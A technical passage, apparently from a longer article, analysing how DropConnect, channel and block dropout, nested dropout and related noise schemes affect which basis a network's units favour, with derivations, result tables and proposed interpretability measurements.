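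DropConnect's noise differs from unit dropout's in other respects. Suppose a unit reads two inputs of 1 through weights of 2 and −1, so its noiseless pre-activation is 1. At a rate of 0.5, unit dropout changes this to 0 or 2. DropConnect can also remove the positive weight and keep the negative one, which gives −2. If the weights are 1 and −1, the noiseless pre-activation is 0 and unit dropout adds no noise, but DropConnect still produces 2 or −2 half the time.

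Wan and colleagues treated each unit's pre-activation as normal at test time, since a sum of many independent terms of similar size is approximately normal. They computed its mean and variance, drew 1,000 samples from the matching normal distribution, applied the activation function to each sample and averaged the results. The usual shortcut, which averages the masks before the activation function, can be badly wrong for ReLU. For example, if a pre-activation is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, applying ReLU to its mean gives 0, but the mean after ReLU is about 0.4.

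The same approximation suggests that DropConnect has little effect on the receiving layer's basis at the start of training. If the initial weights are independent normal draws, the noise variance is nearly the same for every unit. With 1,000 inputs of equal size, it typically varies by about 4.5% between units, so the noise is close to isotropic. The noise can favor the units' axes more strongly only as the weights become less uniform.

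### Results as a regularizer

Wan and colleagues tested DropConnect on image classifiers trained with SGD with momentum. The table gives the average test error, in percent, over five networks. The networks for handwritten digits had two fully connected layers of 800 units, and the others had one fully connected layer on top of convolutional layers.

| Task | Neither method | Dropout | DropConnect |
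|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, ReLU units | 1.62 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Handwritten digits, sigmoid units | 1.78 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Handwritten digits, tanh units | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.36 |
| Small photographs | 11.18 | 11.52 | 11.10 |
| House numbers | 2.26 | 2.25 | 2.23 |
| Objects on cluttered backgrounds | 4.48 | 3.96 | 4.14 |

DropConnect did better than dropout in four of the six comparisons, but the difference on house numbers was smaller than the variation between networks. Averaging the predictions of 12 DropConnect networks gave an error of 9.32% on the small photographs, a record at the time. On handwritten digits, averaging five DropConnect networks gave an error of 0.21%, also a record, but averaging five networks trained with neither method worked equally well.

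Wan and colleagues reported error rates and training curves but did not examine what single units responded to, so their results provide little evidence about the preferred basis. The best available guide to the basis is the penalty that DropConnect adds to the training objective.

### Where the mask goes

In a network with a linear readout U and squared loss, DropConnect can mask either the weights that leave the last hidden layer or those that enter it. As before, uᵢ denotes the outgoing weights of hidden unit i.

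If it masks the outgoing weights, output k is Σᵢ m_ki U_ki hᵢ, which has a variance of λ Σᵢ U_ki² hᵢ². Adding up the outputs and averaging over the data gives

λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² E[hᵢ²],

which is exactly the penalty for dropout on the hidden units. The result doesn't depend on how the activations are correlated or on the activation function that produced them. With this placement, DropConnect and unit dropout have the same preferred basis and favour the same orientations.

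Masking the incoming weights of a linear hidden layer gives each hidden unit independent noise with variance λ Σ_b v_bi² x_b². The readout passes this noise on in proportion to ‖uᵢ‖², so the penalty is

λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² Σ_b v_bi² E[x_b²].

Unit dropout on the same hidden layer would instead add

λ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖² E[(Σ_b v_bi x_b)²].

Both penalties depend on the hidden units' axes. The DropConnect penalty also depends on the input axes, because it sums the squares of the inputs' individual contributions. The unit-dropout penalty squares the total contribution, so it contains the same terms plus the cross terms v_bi v_ci E[x_b x_c] for every pair of different inputs b and c. The two penalties are therefore equal for all weights only if the product of any two different inputs averages to zero.

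### A missing condition in the equivalence theorem

Pal and colleagues state in Theorem 13 of their supplement that DropConnect on the incoming weights adds the same penalty as dropout on the hidden units, which is the equivalence mentioned earlier for linear networks. They state it for any inputs, including those computed by earlier layers of a deep network, but in the direct calculation the two penalties are equal only when the cross terms cancel.

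The condition is missing from one step of the proof. Pal and colleagues first split the expected loss into the noiseless error and a variance, then split the variance into one term per hidden unit. Both steps are valid because the masks on different units' incoming weights are independent. They then replace the variance of Σ_b m_bi v_bi x_b with λ(Σ_b v_bi x_b)², justifying this only by the independence of the mask entries for a single unit. But that independence gives λ Σ_b v_bi² x_b². Their expression would be correct if all the weights entering a unit shared one multiplier, as in unit dropout.

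Their experiment could not have shown the difference because it used 1,000 inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, for which the cross terms are close to zero. With 50 hidden units and random weights like those at the start of training, the two penalties would typically differ by less than 1%. Their deep-network experiments tested a scheme that drops blocks of units, not DropConnect.

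The condition can fail even for statistically independent inputs, because it depends on the average of the product x_b x_c without the means subtracted. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the product of two activations averages to zero only if the two units are never active together. Suppose two independent inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that E[x_b²] = 1/3 and E[x₁x₂] = 1/4. If a hidden unit adds them with weights of 1 and has an outgoing weight vector of length 1, DropConnect adds a penalty of 0.67λ and unit dropout adds 1.17λ. If the hidden unit instead subtracts one input from the other, the DropConnect penalty is still 0.67λ, but the unit dropout penalty falls to 0.17λ. Compared with unit dropout, DropConnect therefore penalizes a hidden unit more for computing a small difference between two inputs that are usually active together.

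In *Asymptotic convergence rate of Dropout on shallow linear neural networks*, Senen-Cerda and Sanders (2020) showed that masking both the incoming and the outgoing weights gives a penalty of the same form as unit dropout when the inputs are whitened. Whitened inputs have been rescaled and mixed so that each has the same mean square and the products of different inputs average to zero. The penalty is λ′ Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖², with a noise strength of λ′ = (1 + λ)² − 1 instead of λ. At a dropout rate of 0.5, this penalty is three times as strong as the one from dropping hidden units.

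For a network with one output and r hidden units, they also estimated how quickly training approaches the best solution once it is nearby. The distance shrinks roughly as e^(−ωt), where t is training time and

ω ≈ 2λ′σ / ((1 + λ′)(r + λ′)).

Here σ measures the strength of the relationship the network has to learn, and setting λ′ = λ gives ω for unit dropout. The best solution in this case spreads a single feature evenly over all the hidden units, and ω describes the last stage of that spreading. With 100 hidden units and a dropout rate of 0.5, ω is 0.015σ for DropConnect on both sets of weights and 0.010σ for unit dropout. In wide layers ω falls in proportion to 1/r, so training might end well before the loads are equal.

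Whitening the inputs hides DropConnect's effect on which input basis the network prefers. When all inputs have the same mean square and no cross terms, the penalty depends on the incoming weights only through their total squared length ‖vᵢ‖², which doesn't change if the inputs and weights rotate together. Whitening also mixes the input coordinates, so masking weights after whitening differs from masking them before.

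Without whitening, much of the linear theory still applies. The sum Σ_b v_bi² E[x_b²] is the mean square that hidden unit i would have if each input kept its own mean square but the cross terms were zero. DropConnect on the incoming weights therefore adds the penalty that unit dropout would add for those simplified inputs. By the same argument as for unit dropout, the penalty for any given function is smallest when

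‖uᵢ‖ √(Σ_b v_bi² E[x_b²])

is the same for every hidden unit. DropConnect still equalizes the hidden layer, then, but it measures each unit's load without regard to correlations between the inputs.

### Spreading a feature at both ends

The simplest case in which the theorem fails also shows what DropConnect favours on the input side. Suppose an input feature has a mean square of 1, and one hidden unit reads it and passes it to the output with a weight of 1. If the feature lies on a single input coordinate, the unit reads it through one weight of 1, and DropConnect on that weight adds a penalty of λ. If the feature is spread equally over two coordinates, each has a mean square of 1/2, and the unit reads each through a weight of 1/√2. The penalty is then

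λ(½ · ½ + ½ · ½) = λ/2.

Unit dropout on the hidden unit adds λ in both cases, because the hidden unit's activation is the same.

Dropout on the input units would also favour the spread version, since it disturbs the two coordinates independently. DropConnect differs in that it favours spreading the feature across both the input coordinates and the hidden units. If the feature is spread equally over *a* input coordinates and *n* hidden units read it equally, dropout on the inputs adds a penalty of λ/*a*, dropout on the hidden units adds λ/*n*, and DropConnect on the weights between them adds λ/(*an*).

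| Arrangement | Dropout on inputs | Dropout on hidden units | DropConnect between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input, one hidden unit | λ | λ | λ |
| Two inputs, one hidden unit | λ/2 | λ | λ/2 |
| One input, two hidden units | λ | λ/2 | λ/2 |
| Two inputs, two hidden units | λ/2 | λ/2 | λ/4 |

The advantage comes from averaging over more connections. *Universal Approximation in Dropout Neural Networks* (Manita, Peletier and colleagues, 2020) uses the same idea to prove that networks with randomly masked weights can approximate any continuous function. The proof replaces each connection with many parallel ones that have independent masks, so the noise in their average becomes small. An ordinary layer has only one weight between any two units, so parallel connections require copies of the units. The proof shows that a large enough network can keep the noise small in this way, but not that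 training will find such a solution.

With more than one feature, spreading the features across input coordinates does not always lower the DropConnect penalty. Suppose a two-coordinate input contains two uncorrelated features in perpendicular directions, with mean squares P₁ and P₂. Two hidden units read one feature each. Each unit's incoming weight vector has length 1, and their outgoing weight vectors have squared lengths c₁ and c₂. If the features lie on the input axes, the penalty is λ(c₁P₁ + c₂P₂). If they lie at 45 degrees to the axes, each input coordinate carries half of each feature's mean square, and the penalty is λ(c₁ + c₂)(P₁ + P₂)/2.

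If the mean squares are 4 and 1 and the squared outgoing weights are also 4 and 1, the penalty is 17λ on the axes and 12.5λ at 45 degrees, the same as for the tied autoencoder. But if the network relies most on the smaller feature, so that the squared outgoing weights are 1 and 4, the penalty is 8λ on the axes and still 12.5λ at 45 degrees. The penalty is lower on the axes because keeping the features on separate coordinates prevents the larger feature from adding noise to the smaller, more important one.

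This preference for the axes can disappear when the earlier layers are also learning. They can amplify the weak feature and shrink the strong one, and the hidden units' weights can adjust to compensate. In this example, such rescaling can lower the penalty at 45 degrees to 8λ, the same as on the axes. The preference should last only if something else fixes the features' sizes, such as normalization or other units that receive the same inputs.

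### Single weights and single units

Although DropConnect masks each weight separately, its penalty gives no general reason to expect sparse connections, where each unit depends on only a few inputs. The penalty on each incoming weight is proportional to its square, as in ordinary weight decay, but with a separate strength for each weight. When several inputs carry the same information, a squared penalty is lower for many small weights than for one large one. With whitened inputs, the penalty is the same for all sets of incoming weights with the same total squared length.

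A preference for single weights would differ from a preference for single units. A unit that reads one feature from a hundred inputs through a hundred small weights would be easy to interpret, although no single weight would mean much. A layer could also have very few nonzero weights and still connect units that each respond to several features. An analyst should therefore measure weight sparsity and feature alignment separately.

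### What the penalty leaves out

Even when DropConnect and unit dropout add the same penalty, they send different noise to the next layer. Unit dropout scales a unit's input to every downstream unit by the same random factor, whereas DropConnect scales each of those inputs independently. If a unit with activation 1 feeds two downstream units through weights of 1, unit dropout at a rate of 0.5 gives them (0, 0) or (2, 2), while DropConnect at the same rate gives them (0, 0), (0, 2), (2, 0) or (2, 2). Squared loss sums the error in each downstream unit separately, so its expected value is the same under both methods, but a later unit that computes the difference between the two downstream units receives noise only from DropConnect.

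A similar distinction holds for cross-entropy. Suppose the two readers are the scores of two classes and the first class is correct. The loss then depends only on the difference between the scores. The table gives the average loss at a rate of 0.5.

| Outgoing weights | No noise | Unit dropout | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Under squared loss, both schemes would add a penalty of 2 in both rows. Under cross-entropy, unit dropout is more harmful when the unit helps to separate the classes, and DropConnect is more harmful when the unit raises both scores equally. Useful units in a classifier help to separate the classes, so DropConnect on the final weights may create less pressure to copy those units than unit dropout at the same rate. This calculation covers only a single unit, and a real network could rearrange its weights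 in response.

In the ReLU output model, masking the weights that produce the readings gives the same expected loss as masking the hidden units, in every orientation and at any noise strength. The output ReLU acts on each reading separately and the loss adds up the errors, so the expected loss depends only on the distribution of each individual reading, which is the same under both masks. Repeating the toy experiment with DropConnect on these weights should therefore give the same orientations as unit dropout at every rate. If it didn't, the cause would have to be random variation between training steps.

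Masking the weights that enter the hidden layer of the same model should give similar results to masking the units when features are very sparse. With one active feature, each hidden unit receives its value through a single weight, so masking that weight is the same as masking the unit. With several active features, each contribution to a hidden unit is masked separately, and the two schemes may favour different orientations. Training both versions over a range of feature probabilities would show whether the choice of scheme changes how features line up.

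## Whether masking whole channels singles out axes or subspaces

Unit dropout and DropConnect draw a separate random number for every unit or weight. Other schemes multiply a whole group of activations by the same random number, and the symmetry they break depends on how they form the groups. In a convolutional layer, the obvious group is a channel.

### Why independent masks average out

Tompson and colleagues dropped whole channels because neighbouring positions usually have similar values. If a later step averages over positions, most of the noise from masking each position independently cancels. The clearest case is average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean over all positions.

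Suppose a channel has the same activation a at all 49 positions of a 7×7 map. Channel dropout multiplies every position by the same m, so the average-pooled value is ma, with variance λa². Position-wise dropout at the same rate multiplies a by the mean of 49 independent multipliers, so the variance is λa²/49.

Channel dropout just before average pooling is identical to unit dropout just after it, because multiplying every activation in a channel by the same mask value m also multiplies their mean by m. Results for unit dropout therefore apply to the pooled channels. In this example, position-wise dropout at a rate of 0.5 adds only as much noise to the pooled value as unit dropout at a rate of 0.02.

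The factor of 49 depends on the activations being equal. If the channel is active at a single position, only one multiplier matters, so channel dropout and independent masks add the same noise. Independent masks add more noise if the next layer subtracts one position from its neighbour. When both activations equal a, their difference stays zero under channel dropout but has a variance of 2λa² under independent masks.

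Tompson and colleagues applied dropout just before a 1×1 convolution, which mixes channels but not positions. If all later layers also treat positions separately, and the loss adds up the errors at each position, masking whole channels gives exactly the same expected loss as masking each activation independently, because the noise at any one position has the same distribution. The expected loss therefore favours the same orientations under both schemes. The schemes would still differ in how much the gradient varies between training steps, because the noise from independent masks partly cancels when gradients for the shared weights are summed over many positions. SpatialDropout improved their results most on a dataset with only 3,987 training images, but they measured how accurately the network located body joints and did not examine what its channels represented.

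### Freedom inside a block

Pal and colleagues derived the penalty for masking groups of units in a linear network with one hidden layer. They divided the hidden units into fixed blocks and gave each block its own multiplier. Let Uᵢ and Vᵢ hold the outgoing and incoming weights of block i, and let X hold the training inputs. The block contributes UᵢVᵢᵀX to the output, and the noise changes this by (mᵢ − 1)UᵢVᵢᵀX. The multipliers are independent, so the expected squared error rises by

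λ Σᵢ ‖UᵢVᵢᵀX‖²_F,

where ‖·‖²_F is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This is the general covariance formula with a block-diagonal mask covariance.

Rotating the units inside block i replaces Uᵢ with UᵢR and Vᵢ with VᵢR. The penalty stays the same because UᵢRRᵀVᵢᵀ = UᵢVᵢᵀ. A rotation that mixes units from different blocks preserves the sum of the blocks' contributions, and therefore the network's output, but it generally changes the individual contributions and the penalty.

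The noise itself has the same symmetry, at any strength and for any loss, because all the units in a block share one multiplier. Group masking therefore singles out subspaces of the activation space, but no particular axes within them. For example, a rotation of four units has six independent angles. Unit dropout leaves none of them free to vary continuously, whereas masking two blocks of two units leaves two free, one per block.

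The table shows the effect on one unit-length feature in a tied linear autoencoder with four hidden units. The first two hidden units form one block and the last two form the other.

| Direction of the feature | Unit dropout | Two blocks of two units |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | λ | λ |
| (1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0) | λ/2 | λ |
| (1/√2, 0, 1/√2, 0) | λ/2 | λ/2 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | λ/4 | λ/2 |

Spreading the feature over both blocks halves the block penalty, but spreading it within a block doesn't change the penalty. The linear theory therefore still favors even spreading, but across blocks rather than units.

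### Channels as axes

A channel in a convolutional layer is a block whose members are image positions. The block penalty alone would allow any rotation of those positions, but the architecture does not, because a convolution applies the same weights at every position. If positions were mixed arbitrarily, the operation would generally no longer be a convolution.

The remaining freedom is to mix the channels in the same way at every position. If the layer has no activation function, the next layer's weights can undo this mixing exactly, as in a fully connected linear layer. Channel dropout breaks this symmetry because each channel has its own multiplier. It therefore singles out axes in the space of channels, even though it masks groups of activations. Position-wise dropout singles out the same axes, and average pooling weakens but does not eliminate its preference among orientations.

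*Data Dropout in Arbitrary Basis for Deep Network Regularization* describes masking rotated combinations of channels, which singles out those combinations rather than the individual channels. It also describes rotating and masking positions, with the same operation for every channel. That version would not single out any basis for the channels.

*Don't ignore Dropout in Fully Convolutional Networks* (2019) justifies channel dropout by arguing that each channel in principle detects one feature, so dropping the channel removes that feature from the whole image. This assumes that features already align with channels, which is what needs explaining. The paper adds that downsampling may make a channel detect different features in different parts of the image. The penalty also gives no general reason to expect one feature per channel. With average pooling and a linear readout, it favours copying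 a feature across several channels, and dropping one of them would then not remove the feature.

### DropBlock

In *DropBlock*, Ghiasi, Lin and Le (2018) proposed dropping square regions of a channel. This is close to ordinary dropout when the region is a single position, and close to SpatialDropout when it covers the whole map. They wanted to drop enough neighbouring positions that the network could not recover the missing information from those nearby.

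If all channels share one region mask, each position's vector of channel values is either kept or dropped as a whole. Mixing the channels does not change this noise, so the channel axes remain arbitrary. If each channel has its own region mask, the noise singles out the channel axes, as channel dropout does.

Ghiasi and colleagues found that a separate mask for each channel tended to give better accuracy than a shared one, but this is not evidence that channels line up with features. Their main network, ResNet-50, follows each convolution with batch normalization, which rescales each channel separately, and a ReLU. Both operations already single out the channel axes, so a shared mask could not have restored the freedom to mix channels.

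The table gives the percentage of images that ResNet-50 classified correctly on ImageNet, a dataset of 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| Noise during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.51 |
| Ordinary dropout | 76.80 |
| Whole layers (DropPath) | 77.10 |
| Whole channels (SpatialDropout) | 77.41 |
| Regions of channels (DropBlock) | 78.13 |

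The differences are much larger than the variation between runs, but the shape of the mask may not explain all of them. DropBlock's best configuration also masked the skip connections, which carry activations past a group of layers, and raised the dropout rate gradually during training. The dropout and SpatialDropout networks masked only the convolutional branches.

Networks trained with 7×7 regions dropped also performed well when Ghiasi and colleagues dropped single positions at test time, but networks trained with single positions dropped performed badly when tested with 7×7 regions dropped. Maps of the image areas that influenced each classification showed that DropBlock networks relied on several separate areas, while networks without it tended to rely on one or a few. DropBlock thus seems to spread evidence over the image, which is different from spreading a feature over channels.

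### How block size affects weak features

Block size also changes which functions a linear network tends to learn. To keep the penalty effective in wide networks, Pal and colleagues set the noise strength to λ₁ times the number of blocks, where λ₁ is the strength for a single block. They proved that the best weights are then balanced, meaning ‖UᵢVᵢᵀX‖_F is the same for every block.

The smallest penalty for a given output depends on its singular values a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ …, the strengths of its independent directions. For blocks of r units, it is

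λ₁ [Σᵢ₍ᵢ<ρ₎ aᵢ² + (Σᵢ₍ᵢ≥ρ₎ aᵢ)² / (r − ρ + 1)],

where ρ is the whole number from 1 to r that makes the expression largest. Apart from λ₁, this is the square of the spectral k-support norm. In plain terms, each of the strongest directions costs its own square, and the network pays for the weaker ones together, according to the square of their sum.

For an output with strengths 4, 1 and 1, the minimum penalty under unit dropout is (4 + 1 + 1)²λ₁ = 36λ₁. One optimal arrangement uses six units, four for the strong direction and one for each weak direction. Dropping blocks of two units lowers the minimum to 20λ₁, which two blocks can achieve if each carries half of the strong direction and one of the weak ones. With blocks of three, the minimum is (4² + 1² + 1²)λ₁ = 18λ₁.

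Larger blocks therefore suppress weak features less. Next to a direction of strength a, a new direction of small strength s adds about 2as to the square of the sum but only s² to the sum of the squares. Unit dropout, which penalizes the square of the sum, can therefore remove weak directions, whereas a penalty on the sum of squares shrinks all directions by the same factor and removes none. Pal and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why DropBlock outperforms dropout, since other researchers had obtained good results with the same norm.

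To test the theory outside linear networks, they added a final hidden layer of 80 units to ResNet-50 and dropped the units in blocks of five. Training on small sets of handwritten digits and photographs ended close to the predicted minimum, and all but the smallest singular values were close to the predictions.

The theory still describes a simplified DropBlock, with a linear readout, squared loss and fixed blocks that do not overlap. The original method places its regions at random, so neighbouring positions usually, but not always, share a mask. This removes the exact freedom to rotate inside a block. In a linear network, Pal and colleagues found nearly the same training curves for the two versions after adjusting the dropout rate.

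### Where transformers apply dropout

We can use the same test to determine where applying noise in a transformer favors a particular basis. The residual stream holds one vector per token, and noise favors no basis for it if every multiplier scales a whole vector.

| What the noise drops | What one multiplier acts on | What the noise singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Single entries of the residual stream | One coordinate of one token's vector | The stream's axes |
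| Whole tokens | A token's entire vector | No directions |
| Attention weights | The entire vector that one token reads from another | No directions |
| Whole layers | The entire vector that the layer adds to the stream | No directions |
| Attention heads | The entire output of one head | The division into heads |

Dropout on attention weights is the least obvious case because the mask has many separate multipliers. An attention head computes a weighted sum of value vectors, one for each token it reads from, and dropping a weight removes one whole value vector from the sum. Rotating all the value vectors together therefore rotates the noise with them, however many weights the mask drops.

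Dropping attention heads is a form of block masking. Rotating one head's output changes nothing if its output weights rotate to match, but mixing the outputs of two heads changes the noise. The architecture already separates heads by having each compute its own attention weights, and dropping heads reinforces that division. Dropping heads does not single out axes in the residual stream, because each head adds a whole vector there.

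### Nested dropout

Some researchers choose a mask pattern to give the units a particular order. In *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout*, Rippel, Gelbart and Adams (2014) drew a random number b at each step, kept the first b units of an autoencoder's hidden layer and dropped the rest. Unit 5, for example, was kept only if units 1 to 4 were too.

This breaks more symmetry than ordinary dropout because swapping two units now changes the noise. Only sign flips remain, so three units have eight symmetries instead of the 48 that ordinary dropout preserves.

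Nested dropout also reverses the preference for spreading that the linear theory predicts. Suppose the data vary along two perpendicular directions with variances 4 and 1, and a two-unit linear autoencoder drops its second unit half the time. The autoencoder can reconstruct the data perfectly when both units are present, but when only the first is present, the error is the variance that unit misses. That error is 1 if the first unit carries the higher-variance direction, 2.5 if both directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes, and 4 if the first unit carries the lower-variance direction. The network therefore does best to put the higher-variance direction in the first unit, which is always present, whereas ordinary dropout drops all units equally often and so favors spreading the variance across them.

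Rippel and colleagues proved that, for a linear autoencoder, every optimal solution under nested dropout is also optimal without it, so ordering the units does not reduce accuracy when all of them are present. They also proved that if the decoder's weight vectors are orthonormal, the unique optimum is principal component analysis, with components ordered by variance.

When the variances all differ, the orthonormality condition is needed only to fix the scale of each unit. For every b, there is a single best reconstruction with b components, and an optimal network must achieve all of these at once. Unit b adds the difference between the reconstructions with b − 1 and b units, which is the b-th component. If two components have the same variance, their order and orientation are not determined.

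Nested dropout is the clearest case of a mask provably aligning directions with single units. But those directions are principal components, and each may combine several features. Principal components are all perpendicular to each other, so they cannot match every feature when features are in superposition, because some of those features are not perpendicular.

Rippel and colleagues drew b from a geometric distribution, so late units were rarely present during training. In one network with 100 units, the last was present only about three times in 100,000 draws. They therefore froze the early units once those had converged and concentrated training on later ones. In deep autoencoders, the ordering let them shorten an image's code by cutting off its last units, which is useful for compression and search.

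*Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (2020) applied nested dropout to normalizing flows, which are generative models built from invertible steps. In *Variational Nested Dropout* (2021), Cui, Mao and colleagues made the distribution of masks learnable, so the designer doesn't have to fix each unit's importance in advance. They also describe using ordered masks to build networks that can shrink at test time to fit the available computing power.

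### Networks that must respect physical rotations

Some networks mask groups to preserve a symmetry. In a rotation-equivariant network, for example, if an input protein turns by 90 degrees in physical space, any vectors the network computes for its atoms turn by 90 degrees too. The same reasoning applies here, although these are rotations of the input and not of the whole activation space.

A layer in such a network may store an arrow as three coordinates. Dropping each coordinate separately at a rate of 0.5 could change (1, 1, 0) to (2, 0, 0), which points in a different direction. An arrow along an axis could not be turned this way, so the noise would depend on the choice of coordinates, which has no physical meaning.

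Jing, Eismann and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Protein Structure with Geometric Vector Perceptrons*, avoid this by dropping whole vectors. Each vector's three coordinates share one multiplier, so the noise changes only the vector's length. The noise still treats individual vectors differently from combinations of them, just as channel dropout does with channels.

The software library escnn applies the same principle to fields, which are groups of channels that transform together when the input rotates. QUVA Lab's *Source code for escnn.nn.modules.dropout.field* drops whole fields instead of single channels. But it draws a fresh mask at each image position, so unlike SpatialDropout, it does not remove a field from the whole image. The library restricts activation functions for a similar reason. In QUVA Lab's *Source code for escnn.nn.modules.nonlinearities.pointwise*, functions that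 act on each channel separately accept only compatible field types.

The equivariant network in *SO(3)-Equivariant Neural Networks for Learning from Scalar and Vector Fields on Spheres* (2025) stores complex numbers and applies dropout to their real and imaginary parts separately, rather than masking whole groups. The paper notes that a single mask does not respect rotation, but argues that dropout does so on average, because averaging over all masks only rescales the signal. The trained network is equivariant up to numerical error, because its architecture enforces the symmetry and dropout is off at test time.

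Rotation equivariance on average is a weak condition, however. Ordinary unit dropout also meets it because its multipliers have mean 1, but the covariance of its noise still favours some orientations over others. An equivariant architecture can guarantee that the trained function is symmetric even if the training objective depends on the coordinates.

Breaking the symmetry during training may even help. *Chirality Nets for Human Pose Regression* (2019) describes networks whose output mirrors correctly when a person's pose is reflected. The researchers dropped matching left and right units independently rather than together because they found that this prevented overfitting. They thought this result probably depended on the application.

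## What each variant predicts an analyst should find

The calculations above imply a pattern that an analyst could look for under each noise scheme. The predictions are clearest when the hidden layer has no activation function, the readout is linear, the loss is squared error, and neither the optimizer nor the starting weights favor particular axes. Most real networks meet only some of these conditions, and developers now often pretrain large language models without dropout, so the predictions can't be tested on those models.

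Under dropout, a unit's load determines what it costs to remove the unit. The load of unit i, with activation hᵢ and outgoing weights uᵢ, is ‖uᵢ‖√E[hᵢ²]. Let e = y − Uh be the output error without noise. Setting the unit to zero adds hᵢuᵢ to this error, so the expected squared error rises by

2E[hᵢ(e·uᵢ)] + ‖uᵢ‖²E[hᵢ²].

At the best outgoing weights, the derivative of the loss plus the dropout penalty is zero, which means that E[hᵢe] = λuᵢE[hᵢ²]. Substituting this gives a removal cost of

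(1 + 2λ)‖uᵢ‖²E[hᵢ²].

This is the squared load times a constant, so units with equal loads cost the same to remove.

In the table, "proved" marks a result derived in a simple model, "toy" a pattern seen in small experiments, and "conjecture" an extrapolation from other results.

| Scheme | Unit basis compared with a random rotation | Load | Duplicates | Cost of removing one unit or channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
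| Bernoulli unit dropout | Different: features avoid the axes at low rates and align above about 50% (toy) | Equal across units (proved) | Among units of the masked layer (toy) | Equal for all units (proved) |
| Gaussian dropout | Different, and close to Bernoulli when the noise is weak (conjecture) | Equal across units (proved) | Among units of the masked layer (conjecture) | Equal for all units (proved) |
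| DropConnect | Different in the layers on both sides of the masked weights (conjecture) | Equal across receiving units, ignoring correlations between inputs (proved) | In the layers on both sides (conjecture) | Equal for receiving units if the inputs are whitened (proved) |
| Channel dropout before average pooling | Different for channel axes (conjecture) | Equal across channels, but not across positions (proved) | Among whole channels (conjecture) | Equal for all channels (proved) |
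| Isotropic noise | No difference (proved) | As uneven as after a random rotation (proved) | No pressure to form them (proved) | As uneven as after a random rotation (proved) |

The last row assumes the isotropic control whose variance grows with ‖h‖². Its penalty depends on the total squared activation and the total squared outgoing weights. Splitting a ReLU unit into two copies, each with activation h/√2 and outgoing weights u/√2, changes neither total, but under dropout it halves the unit's penalty. If a linear layer trained with this control consistently prefers its own axes, something other than the noise has broken the symmetry.

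### Measuring orientation and load

An orientation test needs many training runs from different random starting weights. In a layer of d units, the sum Σᵢ wᵢ⁴ measures how concentrated a feature's direction w, scaled to length 1, is on individual units. The sum is 1 if the feature lies on one unit, 1/d if it is spread evenly, and 3/(d + 2) on average for a random direction. With 100 units, these values are 1, 0.01 and about 0.03. An average well above 0.03 over many runs would indicate alignment with single units, and one well below it would indicate even spreading.

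An analyst can read w directly from the weights of a toy model, but has to estimate it in a real network, for example as the difference between the average activations on inputs with and without the property. This estimate rotates with the layer's activations, so it doesn't itself favor the axes.

Nearly equal loads are hard to interpret because a random rotation also evens them out. Suppose a tied linear layer of 100 units stores 50 orthonormal features of equal strength. If each feature has its own unit, half the units have a load of 1 and the rest have a load of 0, so the standard deviation of the loads is 100% of their mean. In a random orientation it is only about 14%. Dropout should bring it to zero, but an analyst who found 10% in a real network could not conclude much. With a single feature, a random orientation gives about 139%, so the test distinguishes dropout from a random rotation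 far better in layers that store few features.

Finding duplicates requires comparing units, which is difficult between networks because separately trained networks rarely learn matching units. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* reports that the units of two networks matched much better when the second network reused the first two blocks of the first, kept them frozen and trained the rest from new random weights. Networks trained with different noise schemes on top of the same frozen blocks would therefore be easier to compare unit by unit, but they would be unsuitable for the orientation test because they would inherit part of their basis.

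### Scores before and after a rotation

Another way to test the unit basis is to score how interpretable the units are, rotate the layer's activations at random, and score the rotated coordinates the same way. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image classifiers in *Network Dissection*. They assembled images labelled with 1,197 visual concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. For each channel, they marked the image areas where its activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with the areas labelled for each concept. They counted the channel as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area. The layer's score was the number of concepts with at least one detector.

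The 4% threshold is lenient, although Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds leave the ranking of networks unchanged. They also asked people to check the labels. In conv5, the last convolutional layer of the image network AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for interpretable channels, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

Bau and colleagues then rotated the 256 channels of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. The rotated coordinates detected 80% fewer concepts, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. This contradicted an earlier finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random mixtures of units were as interpretable as single units. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, and the score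 fell in both.

The method scores only high activations, so it would miss any concept at the negative end of a rotated coordinate. Counting both ends would at most double the expected number of concepts, because the negative end of a random direction is itself a random direction. That would raise the rotated layer's score to only about 40% of the unrotated layer's.

Zhou and colleagues froze an AlexNet up to the pooled output of conv5 and retrained the later layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original channels and 51.7% with rotated ones. The next layer was fully connected, so it could absorb the rotation in its weights. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, the rotations came just before an activation function, and retraining could not undo them. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the preferred basis when a linear map comes next.

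A drop after rotation also leaves open whether the features are in superposition, since rotating them does not change the angles between them.

### Why a high score does not implicate dropout

AlexNet's dropout is in its fully connected layers, which come after conv5, so the 80% drop occurred in a layer with no dropout of its own. Conv5's ReLU is enough to make the axes matter, and in other networks the optimizer may also make them matter, as Elhage and colleagues suspected.

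To isolate dropout, an analyst needs the drop caused by rotation in two networks that differ only in their noise. If S is the score, the quantity of interest is

D = (S_units − S_rotated) with dropout − (S_units − S_rotated) with the control.

Using isotropic noise as the control removes the general effects of noise from the comparison. The two networks should also be about equally accurate, since a network that has learned less may have fewer detectors in any basis.

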